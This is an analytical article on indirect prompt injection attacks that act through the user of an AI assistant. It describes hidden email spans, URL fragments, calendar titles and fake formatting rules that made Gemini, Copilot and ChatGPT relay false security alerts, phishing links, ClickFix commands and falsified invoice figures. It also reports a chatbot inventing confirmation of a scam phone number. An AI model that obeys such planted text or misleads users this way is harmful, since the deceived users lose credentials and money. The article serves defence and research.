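# Prompt injection attacks that act through the user of an AI assistant

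## Assistants, planted text and gateways on tool calls

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It answers a user's requests, and many assistants also read emails, web pages and shared documents for the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that the model will come across, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Most defences target cases where the assistant does the damage itself, for instance by emailing private files to a stranger. But an attack can also cause harm through the user. For example, the assistant's answer, meaning any text it shows or speaks to the user, may contain a false security warning with a phone number, which the user then calls.

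### One stream of text

A user who types "summarise today's email" sees a short exchange, but the model's input is much longer. The application around the model assembles that input from the developer's instructions (what the product is for, what it must refuse), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request, then adds the text of the emails when they arrive. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that the application sends the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's request for a tool and the tool's output back to the model, which then writes its answer. The body of an email is outside content, text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, and it is in the same input as the developer's rules.

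Developers tag each stretch of a model's input as the system's instructions, the user's words, a tool's output, or the model's own reasoning or reply, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The tags are supposed to rank these parts by authority, so that the model can use a tool's output as information but never follows it as an instruction. OpenAI publishes a "chain of command" for its models on the same principle, with an authority level for every instruction.

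But the tags are only more text in the stream, and Ye and colleagues tested how much they affect the model's sense of who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a small classifier, a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85% as "own reasoning" with correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the style of the text had outweighed the tags. That result comes from one conversation on one small open model, but Ye and colleagues also measured 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the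 probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where it measured the most.

Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever arrives in the field only as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent fix may exist for language models, because a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that SQL's grammar lets a parser separate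 code from data, while natural language does not allow this separation.

Models don't obey every instruction they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in 0 to 2% of runs, though a small model followed it in 26%. More convincing attacks succeed more often. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email, written as routine office correspondence about restructuring, that worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request. Models thus separate instructions from other text only some of the time, and how often they do so depends on wording that the attacker chooses. Some researchers want to make this separation more reliable by changing the network itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture in which the model represents, from its first layer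 onward, which tokens it may execute and which it may not, and reports better separation. OpenAI expected that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune reported in December 2025.

### Turning the assistant on its user

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing at a chatbot, trying to make it drop its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks by someone else. They named these attacks "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker places instructions in outside content to change what the assistant does or says. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, only a way to get planted text (the words meant for the model) in front of it. The planted text can be in a web page that a search will retrieve, an email, or a snippet that the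 victim copies from a site and pastes into the chat. It can be very short if it only tells the model to fetch a longer set of instructions from somewhere else.

The researchers' main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put their instructions in hidden comments on web pages, where a person viewing the page would not see them, and stored the pages on their own machines to keep the public from encountering the attack.

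Several of the demonstrations target the user. In one, the planted text instructed the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The imagined attacker was a state hunting for journalists or whistle-blowers. A researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When the user said "journalist", it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community and a personal code. The code was the name spelled roughly backwards, and it was included in the link, so following the link would send the name to the attacker.

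In another, the assistant told the user that they had won an Amazon gift card, had to verify an account to claim it, and should hurry because the offer would expire. A third planted text specified only that the user should follow a link. The model made up the claims that the link was an urgent security update, was the latest version of Edge, and would protect the user from hackers, so a person with no skill at writing scams could have carried out the same attack. A similar 2025 demonstration against Google's Gemini placed a false security warning in an email summary.

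These demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible. Greshake and colleagues report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, but they give no success rates. They also concede that the model sometimes promoted its links so blatantly that few people would have believed it.

### Tool calls and the gateway

An assistant that can only talk can do harm only by misleading people. Other assistants can also act, through tool calls, which are structured requests by the model for software to do something. To send an email, for example, the model produces the name of a function, such as send_email, with a recipient and a body filled in, and the developer's code runs the function and returns the result, as OpenAI's guide describes. The developer can put a gateway between the request and its execution. A gateway is software that allows, changes or blocks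 what passes between the model and the outside world.

Placing the check outside the thing one cannot trust is an old idea. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people could write programs, and one of them might be hostile. The operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, with unrestricted access to memory, and nobody could check all of that. Anderson proposed to concentrate the checking in a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes (to data, to other programs, to devices) with what its user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

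- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, for every program, the operating system included.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it to be correct.

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the second requirement into a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. When an assistant calls a tool, the immediate source is always the model, which has read the words of a developer, a user and possibly a stranger in a single stream. A gateway that receives only the tool call cannot determine which of them prompted it. Progent, a gateway that Narisetty and colleagues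 examined, therefore checks the tool's name and arguments but not where the arguments came from.

A gateway on tool calls is often enough to stop an attack even when planted text has fooled the model. For example, an email assistant's gateway might let it read any message in the inbox but send mail only to the user's contacts. An attacker's email contains planted text telling the model to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model complies and produces a send_email call. The gateway doesn't find the recipient among the contacts, so it refuses the call and no invoices are sent.

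David C recommends placing fixed rules around the model to limit what a successful injection can achieve, and some experimental evidence supports this. When Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent around a small open model, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completed under attack also fell, from about 45% to 27%. They acknowledge that tests with one weak model and one hand-written attack are not enough to show how well such gateways would withstand a determined attacker.

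### The user as the last step

Suppose the attacker keeps the email but changes the planted text to an instruction to tell the user that someone has broken into the mailbox and that they must call a certain number at once. The model makes one tool call, to read the inbox, which the rules allow. It then includes the false warning in its answer, and the user calls the number. The gateway checks the model's tool call but not the phone call, because the user makes it.

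A user-carried effect is a change in the world that a person makes by acting on the assistant's answer, without a tool call. The user dials the number or pastes the command, on a phone or laptop that the assistant's developer may have no control over. The user also supplies the authority, which matters most. Users are entitled to log in to their bank, install software and approve payments, and the systems at the other end accept these requests because they really do come from the user. David C describes prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", a component that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges. The deputy in that account is the model, but in a user-carried effect the model may have hardly any privileges worth stealing, and the user is the deputy with the valuable ones.

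A good gateway takes privileges away from the model but leaves the user's privileges unchanged. As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

For harm to come about in this way, four things have to happen. The planted text reaches the model (call this R). The model repeats it in the answer, in substance if not word for word (M). The user complies (C). And the act succeeds (S): the fraudster answers the phone, the command runs, the bank releases the money. If harm means that all four occur, its probability is

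P(harm) = P(R) × P(M | R) × P(C | R, M) × P(S | R, M, C)

where the bar means "given that". The equation is the ordinary chain rule of probability and does not assume that the four events are independent, which is just as well, because they are not. Planted text that bullies the model into repeating it may produce an answer so shrill that the user laughs at it. A model that repeats the warning but adds "this message may be a scam" has arguably met the condition M while making C much less likely. Anyone who wants to estimate compliance has to measure it on answers that assistants really produce under attack. Compliance with a polished warning that a researcher wrote for the purpose is a different quantity. Nor does M require that the model take orders from the email. An assistant that treats the message purely as data can still summarise the false warning in it, and for the user the result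 is the same.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half of the recipients ask their assistant to summarise the email, the model repeats the warning half of the time, one user in twenty then complies, and half of those acts succeed. The attack works on 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, of recipients, so an attacker who sends 100,000 emails can expect 625 victims. Halving any one factor halves that number, so a control at the bank can reduce it as much as a control in the model.

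Published demonstrations mostly test M. Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat the planted text themselves, which made R certain. They also played the user, so they did not measure C, and they called for user studies as future work. The 50% that OpenAI reports for the restructuring email is likewise only the chance that the model goes along once the email is in its input and the user has made one particular request. In that case, the assistant's own action would have caused the harm, and no person would have needed to carry it out.

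## How planted text becomes a warning in the assistant's answer

### A false alert in a Gmail summary

Gemini for Workspace is the version of Google's assistant that works inside Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. In Gmail, it offers a "Summarize this email" button. On 10 July 2025, *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an email that makes this button produce a false security warning.

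Figueroa works for 0DIN, a scheme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who find security flaws in AI models. As Figueroa's report acknowledges, a researcher discovered this flaw and submitted it to the scheme. 0DIN's case record, *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), credits "blurrylogic" and dates the disclosure to 4 February 2025. In the press, Kovacs's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* credits Figueroa instead, and iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* mentions only an unnamed researcher.

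The attacker writes an ordinary email in HTML, the markup language of web pages, which lets the sender style any stretch of text separately. The attacker sets one stretch, called a span, in white letters of size zero, so Gmail shows only blank space. Inside the span, between two tags that imitate an administrator's message, the attacker orders Gemini by name to end its response by warning the user that someone has compromised their Gmail password and that they should call a certain number and quote a reference code. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter detects only harmless text.

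The recipient opens the email and clicks the button. *Phishing for Gemini* (Melo, 2025), a separate test from a week later, found that the click opens a chat with Gemini and enters "Summarize this email" for the user. Gemini then receives the raw HTML, including the span that the recipient can't see. It summarises the visible text and appends the warning word for word. The recipient sees a summary of the email with what looks like a notice from Google underneath.

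The click may not be necessary. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes a reporter's tests, which reproduced the attack with a link to a phishing site instead of a phone number. The reporter found that planted text also worked in the summaries that Gmail generates automatically for longer email threads. 0DIN's case record lists another trigger, a request to summarise unread emails, which might mean the user never opens the attacker's message. Each extra trigger makes the planted text more likely to reach the model (the R of the four conditions for harm), with no extra work for the attacker.

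Hidden text can also corrupt the summary. Melo got Gemini to give false details about an email's sender, one of the first things a careful reader would check before acting on a warning. In another test, planted text led Gemini to add events to the calendar after a follow-up message. A gateway could have refused the calendar tool call but would not have caught the false sender details.

An earlier version of the attack gave the user a warning without answering their question. In September 2024 Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, sent themselves an email with instructions for Gemini planted in white letters. When the user asked about the email, Gemini was to say that the user's password was no longer safe, direct them to an address resembling Google's to change it, and withhold the email's actual contents. A user who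 had asked about a trip to Cancún would get a warning but no itinerary, and might well wonder why. The 2025 version answers the question first, and a user who compares the summary with the email will find that they match. If anything, this gives the user a reason to believe the warning that follows.

### Orders that a model will follow

Figueroa gives three reasons why Gemini complied: the email becomes part of the model's input, the safeguards of the time focused on text the user can see, and the fake administrator tag gives the instruction higher priority. The last reason is hard to judge because the report includes no trial without the tag.

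If style outweighs tags, as Ye and colleagues found, an order that only sounds official may work about as well as one with official tags. Martin and Yeung began their planted text with imitations of the markers that separate messages in a model's input. They write that such markers are not essential but often make an injection much stronger.

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, has better evidence on wording because the security company varied both the email and the place where the user asked for a summary. It tested Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, in three places: Outlook's "Summarize" button, which puts a short summary at the top of the message; Outlook's Copilot pane, a chat beside the message; and Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and meetings.

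The researchers began with an obvious injection, a bare order to print a catchphrase in bold and leave out the summary. Outlook's button flagged the content as suspicious and refused to comply. Permiso gives no separate result for this email in the pane or in Teams, though it describes the pane as more cautious in most cases and Teams as the most cooperative of the three. The researchers then put the order into a longer email with more legitimate content, and the surfaces diverged:

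- Outlook's button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text.
- The Copilot pane often ignored the order or refused to respond, but in some instances it complied, depending on the email program.
- Copilot in Teams wrote a normal summary and repeated the attacker's text at the end.

The second email was both more naturally written and longer, so the test can't show how much each difference helped it get past the safeguards. Perhaps a detector that reacts to a message made up almost entirely of orders misses the same order among twenty sentences about a project. The test does show that one brand of assistant can respond to the same email in three different ways. Permiso points out that users don't think of these surfaces as different products and will drift to whichever gives them an answer. Someone whose email Outlook refuses to summarise may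 therefore try Teams, where the attack worked best.

An attacker can also disguise an instruction as a rule about layout. In *ChatGPhish*, from May 2026, Permiso turned from emails to web pages, which Firefox users can ask ChatGPT to summarise from a browser menu. The researchers added a block of text to a README, the introductory page of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The block sets out a false formatting requirement: every response must have two sections, and this format overrides all other instructions. The model is to fill one section with a normal summary of the page and the other with a notice written by the attacker, which claims that someone has added a new device to the user's account and includes a link to click.

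ChatGPT filled in the template with a true summary of the software project, followed by the false account alert and the attacker's live link. Permiso then put the planted text into an ordinary web page on its own server and got the same behaviour, so the effect doesn't depend on GitHub. The wording presumably works partly because it asks for nothing that looks harmful. People often ask assistants for fixed formats, and the model still does the user's task. Permiso didn't compare the template with other wordings, though, so this is a guess.

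Some planted text contains no instructions. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint forged an email thread and had an AI tool summarise it. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they made six test emails, with the content in plain view, padded with 30 blank lines, or hidden. The forged content could alter the summary even without hidden text or command-like wording. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the study, reports that the researchers did 60 runs across the six conditions and that false amounts and dates reached the summary. Separating instructions from data more reliably would not help here, because the false information is in the data.

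### Web addresses and calendar invitations

An attacker who uses email has to get past spam filters and the recipient's suspicion. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), a November report from the network security company Cato Networks, describes an attack that instead puts the planted text in the address of a genuine website.

A web address can end with a # followed by text called the fragment, which usually marks a place within the page, such as the history section of an encyclopedia article. The browser requests the page using only the part of the address before the #, then uses the fragment to find the right place once the page arrives. The fragment therefore never reaches the server or the security tools that inspect traffic between the browser and the server.

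AI browsers have a built-in assistant and give it information about the open page. In the browsers on which HashJack worked, this information contained the full address, including the fragment. An attacker can therefore take the address of a bank's real home page, add a # and a few sentences of instructions, and send the link to people. A victim who follows the link sees the bank's real page, unaltered, and the visit looks normal in the bank's logs. When the victim asks the assistant something like "What are the new services and benefits?", the model receives the attacker's instructions along with the question.

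In the callback-phishing test, which tries to persuade the victim to telephone the attacker, the instructions told the assistant to start its replies with a security alert and a phone number and to add a link to a false support chat on WhatsApp. Simonovich tried this on three products:

| Product | False support text in the answer | What happened to the links |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | Appeared, with phone and WhatsApp prompts | No confirmation or rewriting reported |
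| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | Appeared | A click opened a confirmation dialog |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Appeared | The browser often rewrote them as Google searches, so fewer clicks led straight to the attacker |

The safeguards in Edge and Chrome both act on links, so neither would stop a user from dialing a phone number in the answer. The three products were about equally useful to a fraudster who wants the user to call.

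The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Simonovich doesn't explain why. If the models received the planted text and ignored it, a better-written version might succeed, but no rewording will help the attacker if these products keep the fragment containing it out of the model's input. Of the companies whose products were vulnerable, Perplexity and Microsoft reported fixes before publication, while Google classed the behaviour as intended.

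Simonovich also tried five other scenarios. In one, Comet sent account details to an attacker's server in the background, which required the assistant to act by itself. The other four acted through the user and needed only words and links: false news about a share price, instructions for installing malware, a false medicine dose and a false login page. These four worked to some degree on all three products, while the background transfer worked only on Comet.

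Attackers can also plant text in the title of a calendar invitation, as *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) showed. If the victim's Google Calendar is set to add invitations from everyone, the attacker needs only the victim's email address. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, the part of the assistant that reads the calendar passes the titles to the main model. The planted title begins with imitation markers that seem to end the list of events and open a set of instructions. The text that follows often claims that the user has asked Gemini to play a new role.

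Many of these titles also include an instruction for the model to wait until the user types a word such as "thanks". This delay gets around a restriction in Gemini's design that prevents one component from directly starting another. The planted text stays in the conversation, and the user's next message triggers it. In the demonstrations, Gemini used tools to open the windows of a flat, switch on a boiler and stream video of the user over Zoom.

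Two demonstrations relied only on the assistant's answer. In one, Google Assistant read out a false medical result along with abuse. In the other, a user thanked Gemini for listing their events, and it replied by recommending an investment in a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with a link. Nassi and colleagues did not run a separate phishing attack, but they argue from the Kickstarter case that an attacker could substitute a link to a site that collects passwords or card numbers. The mechanism seems to allow this, although a model that passes on an investment tip might still refuse to pass on a request for a password.

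Nassi and colleagues rate each threat with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge, preparation time and window of opportunity, and how much the user has to do. A table combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. They report that 73% of the threats are at high to critical risk, but ten of the fourteen threats they list, or 71%, are in that range.

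They rate phishing "very high", one step below "critical". Its privacy impact is critical, because victims may give away passwords and card details. Because the victim has to type something in, its likelihood is only "likely", while almost all the other attacks are "very likely". For the same reason, phishing scores 0 for user interaction, where most attacks score 2, which lowers the average of its six scores by a third of a point. Even the largest possible change in that score, from 3 to 0, would lower the average by only half a point. Yet the attack fails completely if the user doesn't comply. The rating therefore measures how easy the attack is to launch and gives little indication of how many people would fall for it.

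With a set of defences in place, the study lowers its rating for phishing to "medium". This rating is also a judgement. The researchers assumed, without testing this, that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. Google told them that it had deployed several defences of its own.

### The assistant's credibility

A warning at the bottom of a stranger's email is easy to dismiss. Permiso argues that the same warning becomes more convincing when it appears in Copilot's summary, because "AI output inherits trust the email didn't earn". Companies have spent years training staff to distrust emails but hardly any time training them to distrust summary panels. The panel is part of a product the employer may have endorsed, and it shows the attacker's words in the same tidy format as everything else.

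In Permiso's demonstration, Copilot's answer began with a businesslike summary of the email, followed by a heading that called for action, a statement that someone had signed in from an unrecognised device, and a single link to secure the account. Real security notices look much like this. The user also has little to compare it with, because styling can hide the planted text when they view the email.

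Nassi and colleagues also expect people to trust Google's assistant more than they trust text messages and emails. Simonovich adds that with HashJack the user is on their bank's real website, so the site's reputation also makes the assistant's answer more credible. These arguments are plausible, but none of these researchers measured whether people believe a warning more readily when an assistant delivers it.

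An assistant with access to private information can make the warning more dangerous. In one of Permiso's tests, the planted text got Copilot to search for the user's recent Teams messages with a particular colleague and add what it found to the attacker's link. Clicking the link would send that information to the attacker. Greshake and colleagues' demonstration against Bing Chat also used a link that contained private information, in that case the user's name, but Copilot could draw on a whole workplace's messages and files. Permiso notes that theft is not guaranteed, because it depends on the user's permissions, how the product displays links and the company's other security controls. Microsoft had finished patching the affected products by the time Permiso published its findings.

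The ChatGPhish tests showed that planted text can also put links and images in an answer. ChatGPT's website displays answers written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. When the model copied link or image notation from a summarised page into its answer, the website turned it into a working link or fetched the image. Nothing on the screen showed that these came from an outsider.

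In one variant, the image was a QR code, which appeared in the answer beside the false account alert. A user who scans it continues on their phone, where the computer's usual checks don't apply. On the computer, they could have hovered over a link to see where it led, the browser might have blocked a known phishing site, and a password manager might have detected the wrong domain. Phones have some protections of their own, and many show the address before opening it, so "bypassing" the defences may be too strong a word. But a company that protects its computers closely may have much less control over its employees' personal phones.

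The images also leak information when they load. To display one, the user's browser requests it from the attacker's server, which can record the user's internet address and when the answer appeared. The attacker would then know that the target had just read the false alert. Unlike the QR code, which someone has to scan, this leak needs no action by the user beyond asking for the summary.

### How the attacks compare

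Planted text has to persuade both the model and the user, and it often claims a different authority for each. In the Gemini case, the model received an order from a supposed administrator, and the user received a notice that seemed to come from Google. In the ChatGPT case, the model received a formatting rule, and the user received an account alert. The table shows the claim made to the model, which normally doesn't appear in the answer the user sees.

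| Attack | Where the planted text is | Authority claimed to the model | Does the true answer survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail, 2024 | Email, in white text | System message | No, the model is told to withhold it |
| Gemini in Gmail, 2025 | Email, in white text of size zero | Administrator | Yes, with the warning after it |
| Copilot, 2026 | End of a longer email, which styling can hide | A direct order, with no special status in the published example | Yes, in the Teams test |
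| HashJack, 2025 | Web address, after the # | System message, in the callback example | Yes, with the alert added |
| ChatGPhish, 2026 | End of a web page | Mandatory format | Yes, with the alert after it |
| Calendar invitation, 2025 | Title of an event | The user's own request | Yes in the Kickstarter case, where the link came in a later reply |

Planted text doesn't have to be invisible. Anyone who opens the calendar can see a meeting title, and at least part of a URL fragment is visible in the address bar. These attacks rely on people not reading closely, which is likely when they have asked an assistant to read for them. Removing white text from emails would have stopped both Gmail attacks, but it would not have affected text planted in the other places in the table.

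An attacker seems to do better by keeping the true answer and adding the warning to it, as most of the later attacks do. A user who gets the summary they wanted has no obvious reason to suspect a fault. The model may also be more likely to comply, since adding two sentences to a summary departs less from its task than replacing the summary. However, no one has compared the two approaches directly.

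It is harder to say how often these attacks work. Figueroa, Simonovich and both of Permiso's reports give no success rates. Martin and Yeung call their examples simple proofs of concept, and the likelihood scores of Nassi and colleagues describe how much effort an attack takes, not how often it succeeded. A model can respond differently to the same email on two occasions, so a screenshot of one success could come from an attack that works 5% of the time or 95% of the time. Permiso comes closest to giving a frequency for the false warnings, but it says only "sometimes" and "in some cases".

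Criminals have begun to try the technique. In July 2025, Google told Kovacs's publication, SecurityWeek, that it had no evidence of anyone using the Gemini method in real attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate both their recipients and the recipients' AI assistants.

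## What the user is asked to do: call a number, run a command, pay an altered invoice

A false warning in an assistant's answer does no harm until the user acts on it. The requests that researchers have planted in answers so far all come from older frauds. Criminals already staffed fake support lines and had malware ready for anyone who would paste a command. An attacker who gets planted text past a model can therefore send the user to an operation that already works.

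### Calling a number

Callback phishing is fraud that persuades the victim to telephone the attacker. In the Gemini demonstration, Gemini's answer included an instruction to call a number about a compromised Gmail password, and Kovacs noted that the attacker could then get the victim's credentials during the call. The victim believes someone has broken into the account, so identity questions seem reasonable. The attacker can ask for the current password, enter it on Google's real login page, and then ask for the code Google sends to the victim's phone.

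The fraudster may offer to repair the problem and, rather than seek a password, ask the caller to install a program that lets a technician see and control the computer. Willison (2024) describes a man who asked Meta's chatbot whether a supposed Facebook support number was genuine. The chatbot made up a confirmation, and the number led to a scammer who ran a "download this app so I can help you" attack.

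The app may be legitimate software. Microsoft (2025) reports that criminals increasingly abuse ScreenConnect, a remote management tool that lets an attacker copy files, install malware and watch what the user does. Antivirus software is unlikely to flag the program because many IT departments also install it.

A fraudster running a fake airline hotline may want only the caller's payment card details. EVZ, the European Consumer Centre in Germany, advises travellers never to give a card number over the phone or install remote-maintenance software. It adds that genuine hotlines usually begin with a recorded message and a wait, so callers should be sceptical if a person answers straight away. Someone who fears losing their account will probably welcome the quick answer rather than suspect it.

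The gateway has nothing to check when the user calls the number. The user dials on a phone, perhaps an hour later, and tells the fraudster the password, which the fraudster types into the real login page from another computer. The assistant's logs will record only that it read an email and wrote a summary. A browser that blocks known phishing sites doesn't help either, because the user makes a phone call instead of visiting a phishing site.

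### Running a command

ClickFix is fraud that persuades the victim to paste and run a command as a supposed fix or check. Microsoft first saw it in emails between March and June 2024, and by August 2025 campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day. It made up over a third of the non-malware alerts from one network-monitoring service in the first half of 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix*. A typical attack on a Windows computer goes like this:

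1. An email, an advertisement or a hacked website brings the victim to a page with a fake error message or a fake test for human visitors.
2. The victim clicks a button such as "Verify", and a script on the page copies a command to the clipboard.
3. The page tells the victim to open the Run dialog, a small Windows box for starting programs, then paste and press Enter.
4. The command starts a tool that is already part of Windows, often PowerShell, which downloads more code and runs it.
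5. That code installs malware, most often a program that steals saved passwords and other data.

Early versions sent people to PowerShell or the Windows Terminal instead of the Run dialog. Microsoft thinks warnings about pasting several lines at once may have deterred victims, and that attackers now count on most people not knowing what the Run dialog is for. Some attackers add a phrase such as "I am not a robot" to the command so that the pasted text looks like part of the test.

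The command gets around the browser's download checks because the browser doesn't download anything. When someone downloads a Mac app in the usual way, the file receives a quarantine mark, which prompts macOS's Gatekeeper to check who signed the app and whether Apple has scanned it. A pasted command isn't a file, so there is nothing to mark. It usually fetches the malware with curl, a standard download program that doesn't apply the mark either, according to *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* by the security company Huntress. In the case Huntress investigated, the attacker's script removed the mark anyway, which the researchers found odd.

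Microsoft (2026) is slightly more cautious in describing a later Mac campaign, saying that a command run by the user can avoid "parts of" the normal checks. Newer versions of macOS also warn about some pasted commands. On Windows, built-in tools often load the final malware straight into memory, so it never reaches the disk as a program file.

To hide the command from security scanners, the operators of that Mac campaign had their server check each visitor's browser and graphics hardware. It showed the command to visitors who seemed to be using a real Mac and gave scanners a blank page or a harmless decoy. An attacker who uses planted text could avoid some of this work, because the readable instructions appear in a private answer that no scanner visits. The user has to copy the command without a script to do it for them, but people who ask assistants for technical help do this routinely.

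CloudSEK, another security company, tested this combination in August 2025. Its researchers built a web page with a few visible paragraphs about nerve signals and the immune system. In the page they hid a set of ClickFix steps for the user, repeated dozens of times, and an instruction to the model to ignore everything else and output those steps word for word. They call the repetition "prompt overdose". It is meant to fill so much of the model's input with the steps that the visible text has little effect on the output.

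The researchers tried the page on Sider.ai, a commercial summarising tool, and on a browser extension they had built. Both produced summaries that told the reader to run an encoded PowerShell command. The researchers chose a harmless command, whose encoded part spells "whoami", which displays the current user's name. PowerShell requires a different encoding, so the command as printed would only have caused an error.

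CloudSEK reports that the summary contained only the attacker's steps in "the majority of cases", but doesn't say how many times it ran the test. In other cases, the tool added a short summary of the real page. The researchers conclude that any summariser that takes in raw HTML is susceptible. That is a lot to infer from two named tools, one of them their own, and they list the limited range of models as a weakness of the study. They also used the repetition and the order together, so it isn't clear that the repetition helped. The Gemini attack on Gmail worked with a single hidden passage.

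This summary might not have fooled many people. One version began "To resolve the issue" and then mentioned research into nerve signals, but a reader who had asked about a biology page would have had no issue to resolve. A real attacker would presumably choose a page where a command makes sense, such as a guide to fixing a printer.

### Paying an altered invoice

An assistant's answer can also cause harm without asking the user to do anything. Researchers at Forcepoint made an assistant misreport an invoice. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an Outlook add-in that sent each email to a small program. The program joined the headers and body into one string and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5 for a summary.

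Gibney prepared two versions of an email that looked almost identical to the recipient. One contained an extra 472 characters of invisible text, which made up nearly half of what the model received. The hidden text described the visible message as an outdated draft, supplied a different "authoritative record", and included an instruction not to mention the notice. Gibney set the success criteria in advance and ran each version ten times.

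| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Real deadline, 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. No summary included both versions of the facts, so a reader would not have seen a contradiction.

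The perfect score shows that the result is stable for this email, but not how many other emails would work. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero, so ten runs on the same email are close to one run repeated ten times. Gibney also points out that the test used a single model and that the summariser had no safeguards.

The hidden text in this test still gave the model orders, which a filter might detect. Ahmed's forged threads contained none.

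It is less obvious how an attacker would make money from this. A false amount helps only an attacker who receives the payment, for instance by posing as a supplier, and a clerk who opens the invoice itself would see the real figure. Changing the bank account number would probably be more profitable, but Gibney's success criteria didn't cover that. A false deadline could do damage without any payment, by making someone miss the real one.

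Still, a false fact has a big advantage over a false warning because the user already intends to pay the invoice. The attacker doesn't have to persuade them to do anything unusual, and nothing in the summary is urgent or strange, so training people to be suspicious of alarming warnings wouldn't help. John Bambenek, a security consultant quoted by ReversingLabs, makes the related point that summarisers let people act on the summary instead of the message.

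### Conversations that attackers made

Attackers can also use an assistant's credibility without planting anything in the victim's own session. On 5 December 2025, Huntress investigated a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), which steals passwords and cryptocurrency. The user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS" and clicked on a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results. The researchers had expected to find a phishing email or a fake installer.

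The conversation was real and was on OpenAI's own website, but an attacker had created it. It contained numbered steps, a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, and an assurance that the command "safely removes" files. When the user pasted the command, a script asked for the "System Password", checked in the background that it was correct, and used it to take full control of the machine. The malware could copy browser passwords and wallet files, and it was built to replace two cryptocurrency apps with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase. Huntress found a matching conversation on Grok, xAI's assistant, and similar searches brought up more of these results.

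Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains how attackers make such a conversation. They prompt ChatGPT until it writes a guide that contains their command, trim the conversation to leave only the helpful part, and create a public link with ChatGPT's sharing feature. Then they buy an ad for the link or push the link up the search results.

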